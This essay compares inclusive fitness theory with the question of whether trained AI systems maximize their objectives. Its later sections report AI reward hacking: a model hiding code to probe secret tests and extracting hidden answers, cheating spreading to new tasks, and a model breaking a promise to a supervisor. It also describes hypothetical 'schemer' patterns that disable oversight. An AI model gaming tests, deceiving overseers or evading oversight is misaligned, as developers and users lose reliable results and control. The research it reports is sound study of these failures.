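Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, accepted the asexual model but added a way to vary relatedness, which it had lacked. In their version, each daughter remains with her mother with probability r and otherwise swaps places with a daughter from a random nest. Her own genes then determine whether she leaves or stays to help. Since mothers and daughters are clones, r is also a helper's average relatedness to the queen she helps.

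When relatedness was lower, help had to raise the queen's birth rate by more for workers to evolve. When relatedness was zero, workers did not evolve even if help made the birth rate 1,000 times higher. In that case, helpers assisted queens with and without the mutant allele equally, so their help gave the allele no advantage.

Liao and colleagues also tested a claim that workers are like "robots" that the queen builds, but the original model had let the daughters' genes decide whether they stayed. When Liao and colleagues let the queen's genes decide instead, workers evolved much more easily, and even more so at lower relatedness, because a queen loses little by turning another female's daughters into workers. Selection on queens can therefore favor a different outcome from selection on daughters, except when r is 1, as inclusive fitness theory had long predicted.

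The claim that eusociality is hard to evolve turned out to depend on details of the main example:

| Version of the model, with r = 1 | Birth rate at which workers can evolve | Increase over a solitary mother |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8-fold |
| Daughters stay only while the colony is small | 3 | 6-fold |
| The first worker provides half the benefit of two | 1.5 | 3-fold |

Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, replied that their own formula already allowed for thresholds this low. They also called the swapping of daughters unrealistic, because if r is below 0.5, most mothers raise mainly other females' young, whereas a study that Liao and colleagues had cited found at most 15% of eggs in other females' nests. They added that relatedness was not necessary, since workers evolved at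 zero relatedness when queens were in control. Nowak and Allen had asked why only a few of the many species with the same relatedness become eusocial, and they argued that relatedness could not explain this.

Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, considered this last point obvious from Hamilton's rule. If relatedness (r) is the same everywhere, differences must come from b and c. Holding b and c constant instead would show in the same way that only relatedness matters.

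The swapping may well be unrealistic, but Liao and colleagues used it to test whether relatedness can affect the result, and it clearly can when daughters control their own behaviour. The result under queen control is an exception to the claim that relatedness is always necessary, but inclusive fitness theory predicts it, because the queen is then the actor and the workers lose fitness.

### Did eusociality begin with single mating?

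Nowak and Allen suggested that it would be more meaningful to ask whether eusociality evolves more easily when a queen mates once or several times. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, points out that if a queen mates with one male for life, a daughter is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so even a tiny lasting advantage in raising siblings favours helping. If the queen mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and helping is favoured only if a daughter raises more than 1.33 siblings for each offspring she gives up.

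Wilson had been arguing that close relatedness in colonies might be a result of eusociality, and William Hughes and three colleagues (2008) had already tested this in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. They used the species' family tree and records of how often females mate to infer how the earliest eusocial females had mated. Their data covered eight of the nine lineages of these insects in which eusociality evolved separately.

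They inferred that females originally mated with a single male in all eight lineages. The estimated probability that the inference was wrong ranged from less than 0.0001 for a group of sphecid wasps to 0.043 for the lineage that includes paper wasps and hornets. Frequent multiple mating, with more than two effective mates, occurred only in species whose workers had lost the ability to mate and so could no longer leave to become queens elsewhere.

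In an e-mail quoted in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the study by Hughes and his colleagues left out many lineages that never became eusocial. Nowak and colleagues later added that solitary females may also mate only once, because long mating flights expose them to predators, and that queens of very large colonies may need several mates to get enough sperm. Hughes and his colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it.

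The study is good evidence against the idea that close relatedness arose only after eusociality evolved. But it cannot show how much single mating increased the chance that eusociality would evolve, because it includes no comparison with solitary species.

### The complaint about maximization

In their 2011 rejoinder, Nowak and colleagues said they had never argued that relatedness is unimportant, and described it as an aspect of population structure that affects evolution. They also thanked Herre and Wcislo for correcting a mistake about how bees feed their larvae.

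Abbot and colleagues had written that selection adapts organisms as if to maximize their inclusive fitness. Nowak and colleagues still saw no support for this, and wrote that nobody had stated clearly in mathematical terms "what should be maximized and for which process".

"Nobody" was too strong, because Grafen's 2006 proof, which Abbot and colleagues cited, specifies both the quantity and the conditions. But the proof assumes additive effects and does not show that populations reach the maximum, so it does not justify the reply's unqualified statement either. Lehmann, Rousset and Okasha signed the reply, but their later work set narrower limits on when individuals maximize inclusive fitness. The 137 signatures therefore showed broad support for the theory as a research tool, but not lasting agreement about maximization.

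Allen, Nowak and Wilson continued the argument in *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013). They claimed that the regression method makes no predictions and that it treats correlation as causation. Suppose that well-fed animals have 4 offspring and poorly fed ones 2, for an average of 3, and that a rare allele makes its carriers seek out well-fed partners but has no effect on those partners. Carriers' partners then have 4 offspring each, so the regression slope that the method calls the benefit to partners is about 1. A biologist who took this slope for an effect would conclude that carriers help their partners. The example counts against interpreting the slopes causally, but not against measuring inclusive fitness by effects established in some other way.

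### Where the dispute stands

Later defenders have conceded more than Abbot and colleagues did. Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness predicts gene frequencies in fewer models than number of offspring does. In 2019 they adopted a compromise that Birch had proposed in *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017). Birch accepts that regression slopes are no use for prediction, but still values the general rule as a way to organize research. He thinks inclusive fitness, as a property of an individual, is unlikely to be exactly defined in real populations. It is approximately defined under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton believed built complex adaptations.

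Much of the remaining disagreement is about method, and Rubin's comparison of the two ways of counting implies that field studies cannot settle it. The evidence does favour the defenders of inclusive fitness on the factual question of whether relatedness affected the origin of eusociality.

Wilson died in 2021, and the more recent debate has moved from eusociality to definitions. Benjamin Allen, Nowak's co-author in 2013 and 2015, commented on van Veelen's versions of Hamilton's rule in 2025. Wild and West, who signed the 2011 reply, still defended Hamilton's measure in 2026, but against Fromhage and Jennions's folk version.

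## When could a trained system be called a maximizer of its training objective?

Nowak and colleagues complained that biologists had not said clearly what selection maximizes or by what process. The same questions apply to the claim that an AI system maximizes its training objective. The training objective is the function of the system's outputs that its developers set up training to increase, such as the share of correct answers, or to decrease if it measures error.

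### How training changes a network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times.

Reinforcement learning uses a score, called a reward, instead of a correct output to copy. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes for language models, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the direction of each step as

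E(r ∇ log p)

where r is an answer's reward, p is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the parameters. Each answer pushes the parameters towards values that would make it more likely, in proportion to its reward. Trainers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from r. This reduces noise and means that worse-than-average answers push the other way.

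### Where the comparison with selection is exact

Suppose a system chooses between a few options, each with its own parameter. Option i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, and the average reward is r̄. One training method, natural gradient ascent, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this method changes each probability at a rate of

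pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. The same equation describes competing asexual types with frequencies pᵢ and fitnesses rᵢ, so the comparison with selection is exact here. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) finds a similar match for selection in separate generations, again when each option has its own parameter.

Ordinary gradient ascent differs from selection even in this simple case. Suppose there are two answers, one with a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and the other with a reward of 0. By the replicator equation, the better answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the rate is only 0.016. If the better answer started at 0.1%, ordinary gradient ascent would be 500 times slower than selection. Gradient ascent also favours the more common of two equally good answers, whereas selection keeps their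 ratio constant.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the parameters (or an organism's traits), f is the slope of performance with respect to them, and M rescales the step. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population, so a trait that doesn't vary cannot respond to selection, however useful a change would be. In simple gradient descent, M is constant, so every parameter can move whenever its slope isn't zero.

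Frank calls this a notational partition of change and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. Like the Price equation, it shows what the processes have in common but does not predict the outcome of either one.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) describes another link between evolution and training. It considers a single network whose parameters all change by random amounts. The process always keeps a change that doesn't increase the network's error, and sometimes keeps one that does. If the changes are very small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The result does not extend to methods in which many networks exchange information or mutations alter a network's structure, so it covers only a very simple kind of evolution.

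Training by a process closer to selection is also practical. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method, which calculates no gradients, to adjust all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter language models.

### Five conditions

These results describe how a system changes during training. Whether it ends up as a maximizer depends on further conditions, like the assumptions in Grafen's 2006 proof. This table's translation of those conditions to trained systems is an inference by analogy, and the last column shows where machine-learning research supports it.

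| Condition | In biology | In training | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named maximand | The inclusive-fitness effect, relative to average fitness | The training objective, including any penalties | Proofs for reward with a penalty |
| Feasible set | The strategies an organism could have | The behaviours the network could learn | Inference, with related work on capabilities |
| Control | Effects depend only on the actor's phenotype | The score depends on the system's own outputs | Inference, with a proof for the case of no influence |
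| Proved link | If nothing is under selection and no feasible mutant could spread, everyone is optimal | If training can improve nothing further, behaviour is optimal | Inference, with proofs for simple cases only |
| Same problems | All individuals face the same set of problems | Use presents the same problems as training | Inference, with related work on changed conditions |

Grafen's other two main conditions matter less here. Additivity matters only when several systems affect one another's scores. A network's parameters usually all change in response to the same objective, so nothing obvious corresponds to the conflict between genes with different patterns of inheritance.

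### Reward minus a penalty

Developers often start with a language model that already writes well and use reinforcement learning to improve it. To keep it from changing too much, they may subtract a penalty from the reward. The objective is then

average reward − β × E(log(p / p₀))

where p₀ is an answer's probability in the starting model, p is its new probability, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average is over the new model's answers. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this objective. It makes each answer's probability proportional to

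p₀ × exp(r / β)

Suppose, as before, that the better answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1, and the other has a reward of 0 and a starting probability of 0.9. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the better answer's starting probability by e², or about 7.39, and leaves the other's at 0.9. The better answer's new probability is 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or about 45%.

| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
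|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: better answer 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimal policy: 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the better answer | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

A system that has learned this objective perfectly therefore gives the worse answer more than half the time. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well on the objective. The optimal share of better answers would be 23% if β, the weight of the penalty, were 1, and over 99.9% if β were 0.1. An answer that the starting model never gives would still have zero probability, whatever its reward.

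According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO, the dominant algorithm for training language models to reason, maximizes average reward minus this penalty. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO. Some researchers now recommend dropping the penalty.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that, for a question the model answers correctly with probability t, the reward part of GRPO's objective is close to arcsin(√t) instead of t. Raising the success rate on a hard question from 1% to 6% then counts about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 55% on another. A model that could answer everything correctly would maximize both quantities, but one that has to trade some questions off against others might not. It may therefore be wrong to describe the quantity such a model maximizes as the number of correct answers.

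The same optimal policy can also be described as the one that matches a target distribution, which is the starting model reweighted by reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with clearly stating in 2022 that matching this distribution is equivalent to maximizing reward minus the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends thinking of training as distribution matching. Behaviour alone cannot show which description is right, just as in games with additive effects, where two different payoffs lead to the same choices.

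### What the system could do and what it controls

Anyone who calls a network optimal has to specify the feasible set, meaning the behaviours the network could have produced. Every network would be optimal if this set contained only the behaviour that training produced, and none would be if it contained every imaginable behaviour.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with how well it would perform if it fully used its own capabilities. One task is to build a tower of blocks, which requires measuring the height of each block. A model that measures badly cannot build the best tower, but it scores 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The score depends on estimating those capabilities correctly, much as a behavioural ecologist has to know what a bird can perceive. A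 network may also be capable of a behaviour that training would never produce.

When a network's choices also affect another network's score, the quantity it could be said to maximize depends on whose score training counts, a problem familiar from inclusive fitness. Suppose two copies of one network play the earlier helping game, in which helping lowers the helper's score by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If training credits each choice with the pair's total score, which helping raises by 2, helping becomes more common. It disappears if training credits each choice only with the chooser's own score, which helping lowers by 1.

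Training also changes every copy of a network at once, while a single copy controls only its current output. In the two-answer example, the penalty depends on the probabilities of both answers, and no single answer can be better 45% of the time. The policy is therefore the maximizer, much as Lehmann and Rousset's exact results concern a lineage of gene copies rather than one animal.

### When training can improve nothing further

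*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that, for a few options with separate parameters, gradient ascent on the reward eventually puts all the probability on the best options. With the penalty, there is exactly one best policy. In both cases, a proof links the end of training to optimal behaviour.

Real networks lack this guarantee because the same parameters affect many answers. There may be a combination of parameters that no small change would improve, even though a very different combination would do better. Frank notes that simple gradient descent typically leads to the nearest local optimum. In the earlier example, selection similarly keeps a population with only the A allele at a fitness of 1.1, although a population with only B would have a fitness of 1.2.

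Grafen's condition is much stricter than a slope of zero, because it also requires that no very different strategy would do better. The equivalent test for a network would compare its behaviour with every other behaviour it could have learned, which nobody could do for a large network. Training may also stop before the network reaches even a local optimum.

### The same problems in training and in use

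Grafen's condition of strategic equivalence compares individuals in one population. Comparing a system's training with its use is only loosely analogous, and is closer to the requirement in Hammerstein's streetcar argument that the environment be stable.

Suppose the animal in the earlier example, which hides when the reeds rustle loudly, had descendants that moved to a place where the predator is nearby only 10% of the time instead of half the time. After a loud rustle, the chance that the predator is near would be 31% instead of 80%, well below the 71% at which hiding becomes worthwhile. The animals should then eat, but they would go on hiding because they would still follow the rule that was optimal in the old habitat.

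A network can also learn a rule that works only by coincidence. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs by treating white animals as dogs, because this worked on its training data. The system could score perfectly in training and still mistake a white cat for a dog.

After training, a system may no longer receive any reward. Calling it a maximizer then means that its behaviour would earn the highest feasible score if someone applied the training objective to it. The other four conditions concern training, so they cannot establish this.

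### Behaving like a maximizer and representing a goal

A bee can behave as if it were maximizing inclusive fitness without calculating relatedness. Similarly, the optimal policy in the two-answer example needs to store only one number, the 45% chance of giving the better answer. It maximizes reward minus the penalty exactly, without representing the reward or the penalty. Conversely, a system that represents an objective and plans to achieve it could fall far short because it plans badly.

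In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that training could produce such a model because planning can work better than memorizing an output for every situation. This could happen in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word. The model's own objective must agree with the training objective on the training data but could differ from it elsewhere.

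Alex Turner made a related point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The training procedure uses reward to change a network's parameters, but it doesn't follow that the resulting network seeks reward. His argument is about what a network represents or pursues, so the network could still behave as if it maximized reward on the training problems.

### Measuring goal-directedness

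*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

One of their examples is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They predict its behaviour with a model that prefers cheese but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible, adjusting the strength of the preference to fit the mouse best. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. Guessing at random would give −0.69, so the goal improves the prediction by 0.19, which is the mouse's score. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is always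 zero for a goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

For any choice between two options, the score depends only on how often the system takes the rewarded one:

| Share of choices that earn the reward | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a system that always avoids the reward scores as high as one that always gets it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two. The optimal policy in the penalty example scores only 0.005 for reward, although it maximizes its training objective. The starting model, which usually gives the worse answer, scores 0.37. The measure compares behaviour with random choice, while the penalty compares it with the starting model.

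MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score stayed high when they instead used whichever goal best explained the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal than the one it had.

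A system's score for goal-directedness depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is a perfect maximizer of some function of its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The score also describes only the situations in which they observed the system. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

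*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from a model's internal representations. An agent may take a wrong turn because it is not pursuing the goal or because it is mistaken about where the goal is. Researchers can use these representations to judge the agent's choices against what it appears to believe.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such method measures goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and examining the system's internals does not solve the problem. This is a reason not to treat a high score as the discovery of a hidden goal. It is a weaker objection to the work of MacDermott and colleagues, who set out to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour.

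### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motivations training will produce. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's internal processing that drive its behaviour. A pattern is more likely to influence the system after training if the actions it causes during training lead to its own selection. The counterpart of fitness is therefore a pattern's influence after training, and reward is one of the causes of that influence.

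A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well:

| Pattern | What it aims for | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | Finds new ways to get what it seeks |
| Schemer | Long-term power, for which it first has to survive training | Tries to take power, for example by disabling oversight |
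| Kludge | A mixture of things that went with reward in training, such as pleasing the user | Is less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently |

If training has a single best behaviour, all three patterns produce it, so only a test on problems that differ from the training problems could tell them apart. A system that meets the first four conditions might therefore follow any of the three.

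The follow-up also says that the model leaves out important influences. A system may change its motivations by reflecting on them, and this reflection might be the main cause of the motivations it has. The follow-up compares this partly to human culture, which explains many motives that genetic selection does not, and says similar processes will probably matter in AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another.

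Writers on AI often support such arguments with the example of human evolution. *Deep Learning for Physicists* cites contraception and the taste for sweet food, which once helped people find scarce nutrition and now makes many overweight. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses evolution as a loose analogy but lists differences between it and training. Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn values. Training acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. If evolution had selected brains directly, people might have quite different values. Culture has also shaped human motives, and human evolution has no clear equivalent of an AI system's chance to escape its developers' control.

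The example of contraception is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it mainly illustrates a change in people's circumstances. Even if our ancestors had maximized their inclusive fitness perfectly, the tastes we inherited from them could still have led to fewer children once contraception was available. The example therefore supports caution about using trained systems in new conditions, but it does not show how closely training fits a network to its objective in the conditions it was trained on.

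## What follows if training stops before it converges?

Training has converged when further steps no longer noticeably change the network. The proofs that link training to optimal behaviour apply to training that runs until then. Developers of large models usually stop earlier, when they have spent their budget or more training would cost more than it is worth. The network's behaviour then depends on where training started and how quickly training changes each behaviour, as well as the objective.

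### Small slopes far from the best policy

Gradient methods converge to a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero for every parameter. This may be the global optimum (the best point of all), a local optimum (better only than the points near it), or neither, like a mountain pass, which is level but has higher ground on two sides. A population at genetic equilibrium may likewise have better states available, as in the streetcar argument.

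The slope can be almost zero even where much better behaviour is possible. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao et al., 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn 5, 4 and 4. A policy that takes the best action 0.2% of the time and divides the rest almost equally averages 4.002, nearly a point below the maximum. Yet the slope there is over 100 times smaller than for a policy that takes all three actions equally often.

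Exact gradient ascent still finds the best action eventually in such simple cases, where each action has its own parameter. For rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that after t steps the policy's average reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is ten times smaller, training may need 100 times as many steps for the same guarantee.

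### Training to a budget

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and they usually choose the amount of text in advance. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), which compares models of five sizes, every run had a fixed budget of text and a schedule that made the training steps smaller until the budget ran out. The loss, which measures prediction error, may therefore level off because the steps have become small, even if the network is not at an optimum. At the highest levels of compute, the largest models had the lowest loss, so a developer with more compute often does better to train a larger model than to train a small one to convergence.

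A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), describes stopping as a decision based on diminishing returns rather than convergence. On this view, developers should stop when more compute would improve the model too little to justify its cost.

Many reinforcement learning runs also stop before performance levels off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, to the share of problems a model solves as compute increases. *PRISM* (2026) reports that scores in mathematics and coding often kept rising after hundreds of steps.

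The research institute Ai2 tested this by resuming a training run after releasing the resulting model, Olmo 3 Think 32B. Another 21 days of training on 224 processors raised the model's score by more than 5 points on a mathematics test and more than 20 points on a test of following instructions. The first release was therefore well short of what the same training could achieve.

### Two actions learned at different speeds

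Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and the better one earns 1 more than the other. Let p be the probability of the better action, and let the only parameter be its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With a step rate of 1, exact gradient ascent raises the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p), while the replicator equation of selection raises them at a constant rate of 1. The times needed to reach a probability of 50% are then

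gradient ascent: (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)

selection: log((1 − p)/p)

where p is the starting probability.

| Starting probability | Time to 50% by selection | Time to 50% by gradient ascent | Probability after 100 time units of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 | 99% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 | 0.11% |

If training stops after 100 time units, a policy that started at 10% has almost converged, while one that started at 0.1% has hardly changed, though both would eventually reach the same optimum. Gradient ascent is slow at first because a rare action contributes little to the average reward, so changing its parameter has little effect on that average. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the 108 time units. If each action had its own parameter, as in the earlier two-answer example, gradient ascent would take half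 as long, but the pattern would be the same.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* proposes changing the training rule to remove this dependence on an action's own probability. The change matters most when conditions shift, because an action that training has made rare may become the best one. Selection has a different weakness in small populations, where chance may eliminate a rare allele. The replicator equation leaves this out.

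Language models can produce too many possible answers for a trainer to calculate the exact gradient, so training relies on samples. If the better answer has a probability of 0.1% and the trainer samples 16 answers, the better one has only a 1.6% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, all 16 answers have the same reward, and a method that compares each reward with the average learns nothing from them. A model may therefore never learn behaviour that it rarely produces, even where that behaviour would score best.

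Early progress can also lead away from the best action. In another example from Mei and colleagues, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly if their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the action with reward 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. If training stopped after 1,000 steps, the policy would score about 0.9 out of 1 while almost never taking the best action.

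### Does this happen in language models?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new strategies or makes it use its existing ones more often. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions both before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model uses in 1% of its answers would be absent from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time.

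Training often made the model more likely to solve a mathematics problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is what we would expect if training made common strategies more common and suppressed some rare ones that certain problems require. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Training can therefore make rare successes more common, but it may not find all of them.

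A high score alone does not show that a large model is a maximizer, because nobody knows the best feasible score. Further training can show that a higher score was possible, as it did for Olmo, but a failure to improve would not show that the model had reached the maximum.

### A good score from a narrow rule

A network can also score well in training by learning a rule that fails elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the experimenters taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model almost always answered as Alice. The experimenters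 built this weakness into the model, so the result shows that such failures can occur, but not how often they do.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar but unplanned failure. In 814 training runs, they taught two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. In some runs the grader was another language model, set to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

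One of these graders rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, the model it trained, Llama-3.1-8B, then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It had not forgotten them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

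With strict graders, Llama also refused 62–95% of the questions about capitals of former states where its own grader would have accepted its answer, earning 0.5 each time instead of 1. It therefore did not maximize the grader's score on each new question. Whether it did as well as it could depends on which rules it was able to follow (the feasible set). One grader accepted 16% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states. If Llama had to treat all questions of the same kind alike, its best rule would be to refuse questions about former states, averaging 0.5 instead of 0.16, and answer those about present-day states, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.5. Llama came close to this rule, refusing 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. If it could have predicted every verdict, it could have averaged 0.58 on former states.

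### Cheating for a higher score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

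METR tried to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

METR's report shows that a capable model sometimes pursues a score instead of doing the intended task. It cannot show that the model maximizes its training objective, because METR did not measure that objective. Under METR's standard scoring, cheating lowers the result. METR also believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

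An experiment can show more directly what training contributes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave the open model gpt-oss-20b further reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. They then tested it on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat.

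The cheating therefore carried over to tasks outside the training set. But a model that maximized its test results would have cheated on every task where it could, and that share is probably well above 38%. The experiment also deliberately rewarded cheating, so it does not show how often ordinary training teaches models to cheat.

### Does score-seeking increase with training?

When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows their intent behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They taught a second copy the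 reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more the model seeks reward in this sense.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. They compared an early and a late stage:

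| Stage of training | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preferences about coding style also had a growing influence, on average, across 14 coding tests, including the promise test. The difference between copies changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed all the documents better.

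Stopping training at a different stage can therefore change what a model responds to, as well as how well it performs. But the evidence comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed other things besides the intended beliefs. With only four stages, we also can't tell where the trend would end.

Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. They also cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that rewarding unintended behaviour can lead to misconduct in situations unlike those in training. That result concerns how learned behaviour spreads, and misconduct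 in those new situations need not raise any score.

Seeking reward is also different from maximizing it. The invented documents were false, so a model that followed them could have lowered its actual score.
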